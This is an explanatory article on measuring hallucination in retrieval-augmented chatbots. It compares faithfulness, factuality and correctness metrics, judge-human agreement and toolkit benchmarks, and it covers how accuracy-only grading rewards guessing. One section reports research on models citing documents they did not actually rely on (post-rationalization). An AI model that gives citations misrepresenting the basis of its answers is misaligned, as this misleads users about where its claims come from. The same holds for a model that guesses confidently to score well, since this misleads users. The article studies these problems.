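The answer about free shipping makes two true claims, so its factual precision is 1. Only one of them is in the reference answer, so measured against that reference, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The old policy supports neither claim, so faithfulness is 0. DeepEval's faithfulness metric would give 0.5 by default, because the old policy contradicts the 14-day limit but not the free shipping. The current policy contradicts neither claim, so the answer gets the full score in that column.

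The four metrics that use a comparison text or the facts all give "90 days" a 0, because it is false and no text supports it. The reference-free judge might score it above 0 because, although 90 days is generous for a laptop, the judge cannot rule it out.

"I don't know" makes no claims, so its faithfulness and factual precision are undefined. It contradicts nothing, so it scores 1 against the curated context. It also leaves out the reference answer's only claim, so its correctness is 0.

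### The scores as overlapping sets

Set notation makes it possible to work out when the scores must agree. For an answer with at least one claim, let:

- C = the claims in the answer
- S = the claims that the retrieved context supports
- T = the claims that are true
- R = the claims that the reference answer supports

C ∩ S stands for the claims that belong to both C and S, and vertical bars stand for the number of claims in a set. Then:

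- Faithfulness = |C ∩ S| ÷ |C|
- Factual precision = |C ∩ T| ÷ |C|
- Correctness precision = |C ∩ R| ÷ |C|

If everything the context supports is true (S ⊆ T), every supported claim in the answer is also true, so faithfulness cannot exceed factual precision. For example, if the chatbot's search had found the current policy, the answer about free shipping would have a faithfulness of 0.5 and a factual precision of 1, because both of its claims are true but the policy supports only one.

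Once the context contains errors, either score can be higher. With the old policy, "30 days" has a faithfulness of 1 and a factual precision of 0, and "14 days" has the reverse. Claims that are both true and supported raise both scores equally, so only the other claims create a gap:

- Factual precision − faithfulness = (true but unsupported claims − supported but false claims) ÷ |C|

The metrics' disagreements over the two kinds of claim can cancel out. If the chatbot answered "30 days, and return shipping is free", both metrics would give it 0.5, even though they disagree about both claims. Similar averages on a test set are therefore weak evidence that the metrics measure the same thing.

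The gap can be very large in practice. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) labelled the same claims for truth and faithfulness in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They gave four small models 76 questions, each with three Wikipedia passages. Of Llama 3B's claims, 91.0% were true, but the passages supported only 37.3%. By the formula above, at least 53.7% of its claims were true but unsupported. The other three models had similar results, with 89% to 91% of claims true and 35% to 45% supported.

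Much of this gap comes from the prompt, which instructed the models to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. The gap should be smaller in applications where the model is instructed to use only the retrieved text. The share of true claims is probably slightly too high, because people rechecked only the claims that GPT-4o with web search had first labelled false or unverifiable. In a sample check, about 90% of its "true" labels were right.

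Fewer than 5% of the claims contradicted the passages, so these answers would score above 0.95 under a rule that passes any claim the passages do not contradict, compared with about 0.4 under a rule that requires support. A team that switched rules could mistake the difference in scores for a large change in its application.

Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a true claim should not count as a hallucination just because the retrieved text lacks it. For fact-checking, they consider finding false claims more important than finding unsupported ones. They also tested whether a faithfulness score could help find false answers when the retrieved text was wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite half of the passages for four sets of short questions to include plausible errors, such as altered dates and places. They then measured how well different scores identified the answers to discard, on a scale where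 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect.

Faithfulness is evidence of truth only when the passages are mostly accurate. For Llama 3B, a faithfulness score alone reached 0.21 with the original passages but fell to −0.03 with the altered ones, making it useless for finding false answers. A method that combined faithfulness with estimates of the model's confidence, including its confidence without the passages, reached 0.48.

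### What an omission changes

Correctness recall counts claims that the answer leaves out, unlike the three formulas above, because it divides by the number of claims in the reference answer. Suppose the search finds the current policy, and both this policy and the reference answer also require the customer to return the charger. The answer "14 days" contains one of the two reference claims, so its correctness precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Faithfulness and factual precision are both still 1, and the answer contradicts nothing in the policy. The omission lowers only recall and F1, though it could lead the customer to arrive without the charger.

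Like FActScore, faithfulness rewards a model for saying less, so a developer who selects prompts by faithfulness alone may end up with very short answers.

### When all the scores agree

For the three claim-based ratios to agree for the same reasons, the answer has to contain at least one claim, and the comparison texts and the facts have to agree about each of its claims. In other words, each claim is either true and supported by both the context and the reference answer, or false and supported by neither:

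- C ∩ S = C ∩ T = C ∩ R

The remaining scores agree only under further conditions. F1 equals these ratios only if recall equals precision, so it differs from them when an answer is incomplete. DeepEval's hallucination score counts documents rather than claims. It is sure to match if every claim passes and no document contradicts the answer, or if every claim fails and every document contradicts it. The reference-free judge must also identify the right answer, even if by chance.

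Retrieving the current policy would satisfy these conditions for some of the laptop answers. "14 days" would score 1 in every column if the reference-free judge accepted it, and "30 days" and "90 days" would score 0 if the judge rejected them. The answer about free shipping would still score 0.67 for correctness, 0.5 for faithfulness and 1 for factual precision. The free shipping claim is true, but the metrics will disagree about it until somebody adds it to both the policy page and the reference answer.

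### What a pair of scores suggests about the cause

A RAG application can fail because of its retriever or its generator, the model that writes the answer. The test can also be wrong because its reference answer is wrong. Comparing reference-based correctness with faithfulness narrows down which of these is the problem.

| Correctness | Faithfulness | Laptop example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
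| High | High | "14 days", with the current policy retrieved | The application works, or the reference answer and the retrieved text share an error |
| Low | High | "30 days", with the old policy retrieved | The retrieved text is wrong or incomplete, the answer omits something, or the reference answer is outdated |
| High | Low | "14 days", with the old policy retrieved | The retriever failed, and the model used its own knowledge or guessed |
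| Low | Low | "90 days" | The model invented a claim, or added true information that neither text contains |

According to Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, documentation for software that compares RAG configurations, high faithfulness with low correctness means that the retrieved text does not contain the most accurate answer. That explanation fits the answer "30 days". But the scores would be the same if the chatbot had retrieved the current policy and answered "14 days" while the reference answer still gave 30. A developer therefore has to look up the shop's real limit before deciding which text to correct. If both texts were out of date, "30 days" would score 1 on both metrics despite being wrong.

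Red Hat attributes high correctness with low faithfulness to the model drawing on its training data. DeepEval's developers give a similar explanation for answers that are on topic but unfaithful, and recommend a stricter prompt that makes the model rely on the retrieved text. In the laptop case, the stricter prompt would probably change the correct "14 days" to "30 days", raising faithfulness from 0 to 1 but lowering correctness from 1 to 0. Developers should therefore check the documents before tightening the prompt.

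A separate score for the retriever helps only if it measures whether the retrieved text contains the information needed for a correct answer. Red Hat's context correctness measures whether the retrieved documents are relevant to the question. The old policy is about returning laptops, so it could score well. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how many of the reference answer's claims the retrieved text contains. The old policy would score 0, which would point to a problem with the retriever or its documents, whatever the chatbot answered. If this score were high and correctness low, the problem would more likely be in the generator, because it received the right information and did not use it.

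Ru and colleagues also divide the answer's claims according to whether the reference answer and the retrieved text support them:

- **Noise sensitivity** is the share of claims that the retrieved text supports but the reference answer does not, such as "30 days".
- **Self-knowledge** is the share that the reference answer supports but the retrieved text does not, such as "14 days".
- **Hallucination** is the share that neither supports, such as "90 days".

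This definition of hallucination is narrower than the one most toolkits use, because it covers only claims supported by neither the retrieved text nor the reference answer. It also depends on the reference answer being complete, as Ru and colleagues assume. The claim about free return shipping is true, but it would count as a hallucination because neither text mentions it.

Some toolkits use the same text for both checks, which changes what the pairs of results mean. In *Understanding QA Correctness vs. Hallucination Evaluation*, a post on Arize's community forum, a developer asks how to interpret the four combinations of results from two checks. One judge decides whether the answer is correct "based on the reference text", and the other decides whether the answer contains anything not based on that text. Both receive the retrieved documents, and neither receives a stored answer. If the retrieved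 document is the old policy, "30 days" would pass both checks and "14 days" would fail both.

You can therefore tell little about whether the documents are accurate from an answer passing one check and failing the other. An answer such as "30 days, and return shipping is free" might pass the correctness check because it answers the question as the policy does, but fail the hallucination check because it adds the claim about shipping. An answer that accurately quoted the policy on chargers would pass the hallucination check but fail the correctness check, because it would be faithful to the policy without answering the question.

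### Whether the model used the document it cites

A high faithfulness score shows that the retrieved text supports the answer. Red Hat interprets it as a sign that the model took the answer from that text instead of its training data, but the score cannot establish this because the model might have given the same answer without the text. Since 30 days is a common limit, the chatbot could have answered "30 days" from memory and then cited the old policy because it happened to agree.

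Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, use "faithfulness" to describe whether a model actually relied on the document it cites. They call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, which is close to what toolkits call faithfulness. They call it faithful only if the document also was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the claim. They use "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then looking for a document to cite. For example, if a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it, the citation looks the same whether or not the model used the page.

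They looked for post-rationalization in Command-R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used 1,444 real questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, for example, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites two passages.
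2. The researchers take the cited words and append them to a different document. In this example, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the new answer repeats the cited words, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for them.

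The model cited the Nixon passage for the answer about *Rocky*, alongside the two original passages. The table gives the results for three kinds of document.

| Document that the researchers altered | New answers that repeated the cited words | Answers that cited the altered document | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
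| One the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", but the 57% is a share of only the 476 new answers that repeated the cited words after the researchers had planted them in a relevant document. They discarded the 30% to 37% of cases in which the words did not reappear. Ordinary users' documents contain no planted words, so the experiment does not show how often the model's normal citations are unfaithful.

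The experiment also gives only indirect evidence that the model answered from memory. The model could have found "Carl Weathers" in the two original passages and added the third citation because the words matched. That citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful because the Nixon passage does not support the claim, so an ordinary check of whether documents support claims should catch it. Citations that are correct but unfaithful, the case in the paper's title, are harder to detect, and this experiment does not count them.

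Adding the missing name to a relevant document might have made it support the claim, in which case citing it would be reasonable. To test this, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document it had cited. The model reproduced the original words in only 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when given a document it had originally cited. The researchers concluded that most altered documents did not contain the claim. The check is less decisive because the model often failed to repeat its answer even with a document it had originally cited.

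A more direct test would be to change the limit in the cited document, the old policy, to 45 days and ask the question again. If the chatbot then answered "45 days", the policy would clearly have influenced the new answer. If it still answered "30 days", the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have relied on the policy the first time and on its memory after the edit. Wallat and colleagues left this kind of test to future work because it would require a better understanding of how the model reaches its answers.

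## 2022 to 2026: tests of the metrics against human judgement

Real judges sometimes misapply their instructions to a claim, which the scores in the laptop example don't account for. To find out how often this happens, researchers have people label a set of answers, run the metric on the same answers and measure how closely its results match the labels.

### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which the metric and the people agree. It can mislead when most answers have the same label. If people label 90 of 100 answers faithful, a metric that calls every answer faithful agrees with them 90% of the time without detecting anything. Like the Fleiss's kappa in Maynez and colleagues' study, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, which it estimates from how often each side uses each label:

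- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, observed and chance agreement are both 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Other studies test how well the metric detects hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people labelled hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the metric flagged, and F1 combines the two. For metrics that produce a score instead of a yes-or-no label, researchers often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

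Honovich and colleagues published TRUE, an early shared test of the metrics, in 2022. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUE as bringing datasets from several tasks under one procedure, so that researchers could compare metrics on individual examples across tasks.

### Kulkarni and colleagues' test of six sets of metrics

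*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of metrics on four datasets, using 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and five decoding methods.

Only two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with labelled answers, so the metrics could be compared with human judgement only on those. Begin contains conversations in which a model had to base its replies on a supplied text. HaluEval contains questions and conversations for which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers, which may differ from errors that models make unprompted. The table gives F1 averaged over both labels, weighted by how common each label is.

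| Metric | How it works | Begin, average of three sets | HaluEval conversations | HaluEval questions | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Chooses a category for the answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Combines the other five | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | Classifier trained on conversations | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | Similarity in meaning to the source | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
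| Q² | Generates questions and compares answers | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UniEval consistency | Pre-trained evaluator | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The LLM judge was the most dependable metric, although it never had the highest score on HaluEval questions or on Begin as a whole. Kulkarni and colleagues call the judge GPT-4, but they ran the smaller GPT-4o-mini. For three of the datasets, the judge's instructions followed the five-category factuality template described earlier, and a reply counted as hallucinated if it added anything to the reference text.

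Some of the other scores are misleadingly high. On one Begin set, UniEval flagged 2,949 of 2,950 replies as hallucinated and still scored 0.75, because about 83% of them were. The ensemble also flagged 2,949, so its second place is partly due to the same high share of hallucinated replies.

The metrics correlated weakly with one another, and on the Begin benchmark the UniEval score tended to fall when the judge's score rose. Two metrics with similar F1 scores can therefore classify different answers correctly.

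Kulkarni and colleagues also expected hallucination scores to improve steadily with model size. On the two datasets for which they generated new answers, TruthfulQA and FaithDial, only the LLM judge's scores improved significantly with size on both. But Lin and colleagues had found that larger models were often less truthful on TruthfulQA, which weakens this evidence against the other metrics. Knowledge-BERTScore failed more clearly on Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer. It gave them low scores because a refusal doesn't resemble the source text, while Critic and the LLM judge gave them good ones. By most metrics, models hallucinated less after training to follow instructions, and also when they chose likely words instead of sampling at random.

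### What happens to hallucination detectors under better labels

Some tools are designed to detect hallucinations without a reference answer or a source. They use signs of uncertainty, such as a model giving different answers when asked the same question several times. Researchers still need labelled answers to test these detectors, and many have labelled an answer hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference answer.

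*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average AUROC of four detectors on three sets of questions.

| Detector | What it measures | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model's own words were | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
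| Length-normalised entropy | Uncertainty across several answers, adjusted for length | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | How much several answers differ in meaning | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | How much the model's internal states differ across answers | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Eigenscore was the best of the four detectors for both models with the ROUGE labels, and semantic entropy was the best with the judge's labels. Switching from ROUGE to the judge's labels lowered every score for Mistral but raised three of the four for Llama, so the "illusion" in the paper's title does not apply equally to all detectors. The largest drop the paper reports, 45.9%, is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one dataset. That percentage is relative to the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31.5%.

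To check the labels, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers. Measured against their judgements, the LLM judge had an F1 of 0.83 and ROUGE had 0.57. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

Length explains part of the problem. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, even when they were correct, and several detectors also respond to length. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, without adding any information, raised measured AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.964. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of several answers predicted Mistral's hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.713, about as well as semantic entropy in the same comparison (0.732).

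### Separating the definition from the judge's errors

A judge model may disagree with people because it made a mistake or because it applied a different criterion. Valjakka and colleagues separated these causes by changing only the judge's instructions. They had three small models answer 300 questions each, and one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A true detail in a model's answer did not count as a hallucination just because the short reference answer lacked it. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.81.

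Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers, first with instructions to judge faithfulness to the reference answer and then with instructions to judge factual correctness. The table gives the kappa between each of five judges and the first annotator under each set of instructions.

| Judge | Answers by Llama 3 8B | Answers by Gemma 2 9B | Answers by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
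| GPT-5 mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, of which the annotator considered 153 hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same instructions more leniently. Switching between these judges could therefore change the measured hallucination rate greatly, even with the same answers and prompt.

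On Llama's answers, GPT-5.4's judgements differed from the annotator's 111 times under the original definition and 33 times under the changed one, so most of the original disagreement came from the definition. In a separate check, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers but kept the faithfulness instructions, and the share of acceptable answers that were flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Lengthening the instructions without changing the definition brought no detectable improvement.

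The remaining 33 cases could be errors by the judge or by the annotator. GPT-5.4 agreed with the first annotator (kappa 0.78) nearly as well as a second person did, but it did clearly worse on Mistral's longer answers. The weakest judge, Llama 3 8B, missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations even with the corrected instructions, too many to explain by differences in how hallucination is defined.

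Nobody labelled these answers for faithfulness, so the test does not show how accurate the judges' original verdicts were by that standard.

### Head-to-head tests of toolkits

Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, compared the faithfulness metrics of Ragas, DeepEval and another toolkit, UpTrain. They work at the investment firm BlackRock, which sells none of the three. They tested the metrics on 7,703 answers from HaluBench, a public dataset with human labels, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout.

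UpTrain separated hallucinated answers from sound ones best, as measured by AUROC, followed by Ragas and then DeepEval. DeepEval gave many hallucinated answers a perfect 1.0, which is consistent with its lenient default rule. The average scores also rise with the credit each toolkit gives unclear claims. Ragas gives an unsupported claim no credit and averaged 0.44, UpTrain gives an ambiguous claim half credit and averaged 0.54, and DeepEval gives full credit and averaged 0.63. A pass threshold chosen for one toolkit will therefore not suit another.

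Sarmah and colleagues left out 1,913 longer answers for which Ragas or UpTrain returned no score. This favours both toolkits, since a metric that returns no score cannot detect a hallucination. Goh, Auner and colleagues (2024) counted such failures in *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG*. Ragas faithfulness returned no score for 83.5% of answers about company accounts and 58.9% of answers to questions that required reasoning over a passage. Many of the answers about accounts were single numbers, from which Ragas could not extract a statement. Switching to GPT-4o-mini and adding a full stop to each answer cut the failures to 0.1% or less. Versions of Ragas released after this 2024 test may behave differently.

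Goh and colleagues work for Cleanlab, and Cleanlab's product ranked first on all four datasets in their test. They also counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, which penalises a faithfulness metric for passing answers that repeat an error in the retrieved text. Among the other methods, Ragas did fairly well on simple questions about scientific papers, while DeepEval's hallucination metric was inconsistent.

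Other comparisons also come from people promoting a product or method. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) tested faithfulness metrics with Qwen 72B as the judge and reported a best, middle and worst result for each. The middle results were 0.94 for RAGChecker, 0.92 for Ragas and 0.83 for TruLens, another open-source toolkit, while the paper's own method reached 0.99 with a smaller model. TruLens ranged from 0.68 to 0.98, probably because it gave many answers the same score and the result depended on how the researchers counted ties. *Deepchecks* (2026) tested a competing product, LangChain's LangSmith, and counted an answer as good only if it was both correct and faithful. Neither LangSmith nor Ragas combines the two into one verdict, so Deepchecks' developers had to construct one for them.

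In *RAG Evaluation Tools*, an October 2026 comparison by the industry analyst Dilmegani, TruLens scored 91.2%, Ragas 88.8% and DeepEval 78.1%, with GPT-4o as the judge. The test measured how well the tools identified the most relevant of five passages, so it does not show which tool best detects unfaithful answers. None of these comparisons includes Arize's Phoenix. In the most direct independent test from 2026, Brabant (2026) compared metrics from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik with scores that two people gave on questions about business data.

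### Faithfulness judges in 2026

In *RAGTruth* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo reached an average F1 of only 63.4% at detecting responses that contained hallucinations, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 78.7%. Judges have improved since then. Newer tests of faithfulness judges show better agreement with human judgement, but most of these tests are small.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness, and Ragas scored the same answers with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and at about 0.80, on average, with Ragas's. In *ragR*, the faithfulness verdicts matched the annotators' 90% to 93% of the time across three experiments.

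An LLM judge and human raters can give similar average grades while disagreeing about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that explains a university's policies to students, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The judge and human raters graded each answer from 0 to 2. For groundedness, their averages were almost identical (1.67 from the judge and 1.63 from people), but kappa was only 0.40. The judge graded some answers higher than people did and others lower, and the differences nearly cancelled out. For correctness, the judge's average was higher (1.44 against 1.24), and kappa was 0.14, barely better than chance. Such a judge could be used to track average groundedness, but it is too unreliable on individual answers to be used for choosing which ones to block.

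Smaller judges can also make many errors on single sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared the labels from several of them with one person's labels for 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3 32B's labels differed from the person's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B's differed on up to 29%.

Developers can improve a judge by adjusting its instructions until it matches human labels, but they then need fresh answers to test it on. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used 540 labelled answers for the adjustment and kept 108 for the test. It chose Kimi K3 over judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek because Kimi K3 offered the best balance of agreement and cost.

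### When annotators disagree

Human labels also contain errors, especially when the source is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained annotators in two rounds to check answers against long documents, but individual annotators were still only about 77% accurate. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected several votes for each answer. A perfect judge scored against a single annotator would appear to be wrong on nearly a quarter of these items.

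Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) identifies two main sources, ambiguous wording and claims that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. If a document mentions a meeting in Paris and the answer places it in France, one annotator may accept the addition and another may reject it. An earlier dataset, FaithBench, labels unsupported content "benign" if a reader would accept it, and labels cases "questionable" if the verdict depends on who is asked. A test that allows only "faithful" or "hallucinated" for these cases will count a judge's reasonable choice as an error about half the time.

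Published labels can also be wrong. Goh and colleagues excluded the HaluEval and RAGTruth parts of HaluBench after finding significant errors in their labels. Kulkarni and colleagues had used HaluEval for two of their five comparisons with human judgement.

### Do faithfulness and factuality rank models alike?

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of Google benchmarks, tested 15 models on both faithfulness and factuality. If these were one ability, a model that did well on one would usually do well on the other. In the Grounding benchmark, which tests faithfulness, a model answers a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer passes if the document supports all its claims and it properly addresses the request. In the Parametric benchmark, which tests factuality, a model answers 2,104 short factual questions from memory, and a judge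 compares each reply with a reference answer.

| Model | Grounding | Rank | Parametric | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 1 | 63.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 2 | 30.7% | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 4 | 76.4% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 7 | 16.0% | 14 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 14 | 57.1% | 4 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between recalling facts (the Parametric ranking) and keeping to a document is about 0.28, which is weak and, with so few models, could be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 was among the best at recalling facts but second to last at keeping to a document. The Parametric ranking would therefore be little help to a company choosing a model to answer questions from its handbook.

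Refusals explain some individual results. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the Parametric questions and got about half of the rest right. But when models are ranked by their accuracy on the Parametric questions they attempted, the correlation with Grounding rises only to about 0.34.

The Grounding scores also depend on imperfect judges. Cheng and colleagues checked candidate judges against human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which were grounded. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 because these were better at finding ungrounded responses, yet their F1 on those responses was only 46% and 50%. The two judges agreed with people on 76% and 72% of all responses, less often than a judge that approved everything would have. Small differences between models on this benchmark may therefore be due to the judges, although a gap as large as the one between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is unlikely to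 be.

Since 2023, Vectara has run a leaderboard that measures only faithfulness, originally with its HHEM classifier as the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a replacement, an LLM judge that is given human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it grades a new answer. Because the judge changed, a model's hallucination rates on the old and new leaderboards are not comparable.

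## 2024 to 2026: separating wrong answers from refusals

A hallucination rate also depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. A chatbot that says it doesn't know the deadline for returns is unhelpful, but one that invents a deadline could cost the customer a refund. Both responses lower accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, by the same amount. TruthfulQA addressed this in 2021 by scoring truthfulness and informativeness separately. Since 2024, several benchmarks have used a separate grade for abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer or say the model does not know.

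### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single answer. An LLM judge compares each response with a reference answer and assigns one of three grades (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*; a different Wei introduced SAFE). In the paper's example, the question is which Dutch footballer scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

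| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the full reference answer and does not contradict it | Weghorst |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know", or advice to search the web |

The third grade covers more than refusals. Another question is about the exact date a Carrie Underwood album went gold, and the correct answer is October 23, 2018. The reply "October 2018" counts as not attempted because it leaves out the day but doesn't contradict the correct date.

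OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, a difference that the accuracy figures alone don't show.

Wei and colleagues suggest reporting two figures, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. An F-score combines them:

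- F-score = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

This score still rewards guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if the answer is right, 2 to the top, so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. At an F-score of 30%, any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues, who credit the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, also describe a score that avoids it by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no attempt, and subtracting a fixed penalty for a wrong answer.

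### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that does not penalise wrong answers. If a model doesn't know somebody's birthday, a guess has about a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

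Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge to grade responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, and a fair response with factual errors should get a 5 or 6, so an honest refusal could score lower than a hallucination. The researchers therefore argue that developers should change how the main benchmarks score answers, because a few extra hallucination tests will not outweigh those benchmarks.

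Grading explains why hallucinations persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of these errors to pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and many appear in the text only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but developers have little reason to do this if abstaining lowers the model's benchmark scores.

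Changing the reward seems to change the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for "I don't know" during training. Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, then:

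- Expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × L
- Answering beats abstaining if q − (1 − q) × L > 0
- This is the same as q × (1 + L) > L, or q > L ÷ (1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. If the shop's chatbot is 80% sure of a deadline, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 under a penalty of 3, so it should answer. Under a penalty of 9, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain.

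An evaluator who wants a particular threshold t can set the penalty to t ÷ (1 − t). (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

One objection is that any single penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, since a wrong figure for a lift's capacity is more dangerous than a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for. Kalai and colleagues reply that the evaluator should state the confidence threshold in the question. The same model could then guess at the acronym but answer the lift question only if it was confident enough.

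*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, tested this idea on SimpleQA. Four models used a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds the two answers inconsistent. Each cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
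|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

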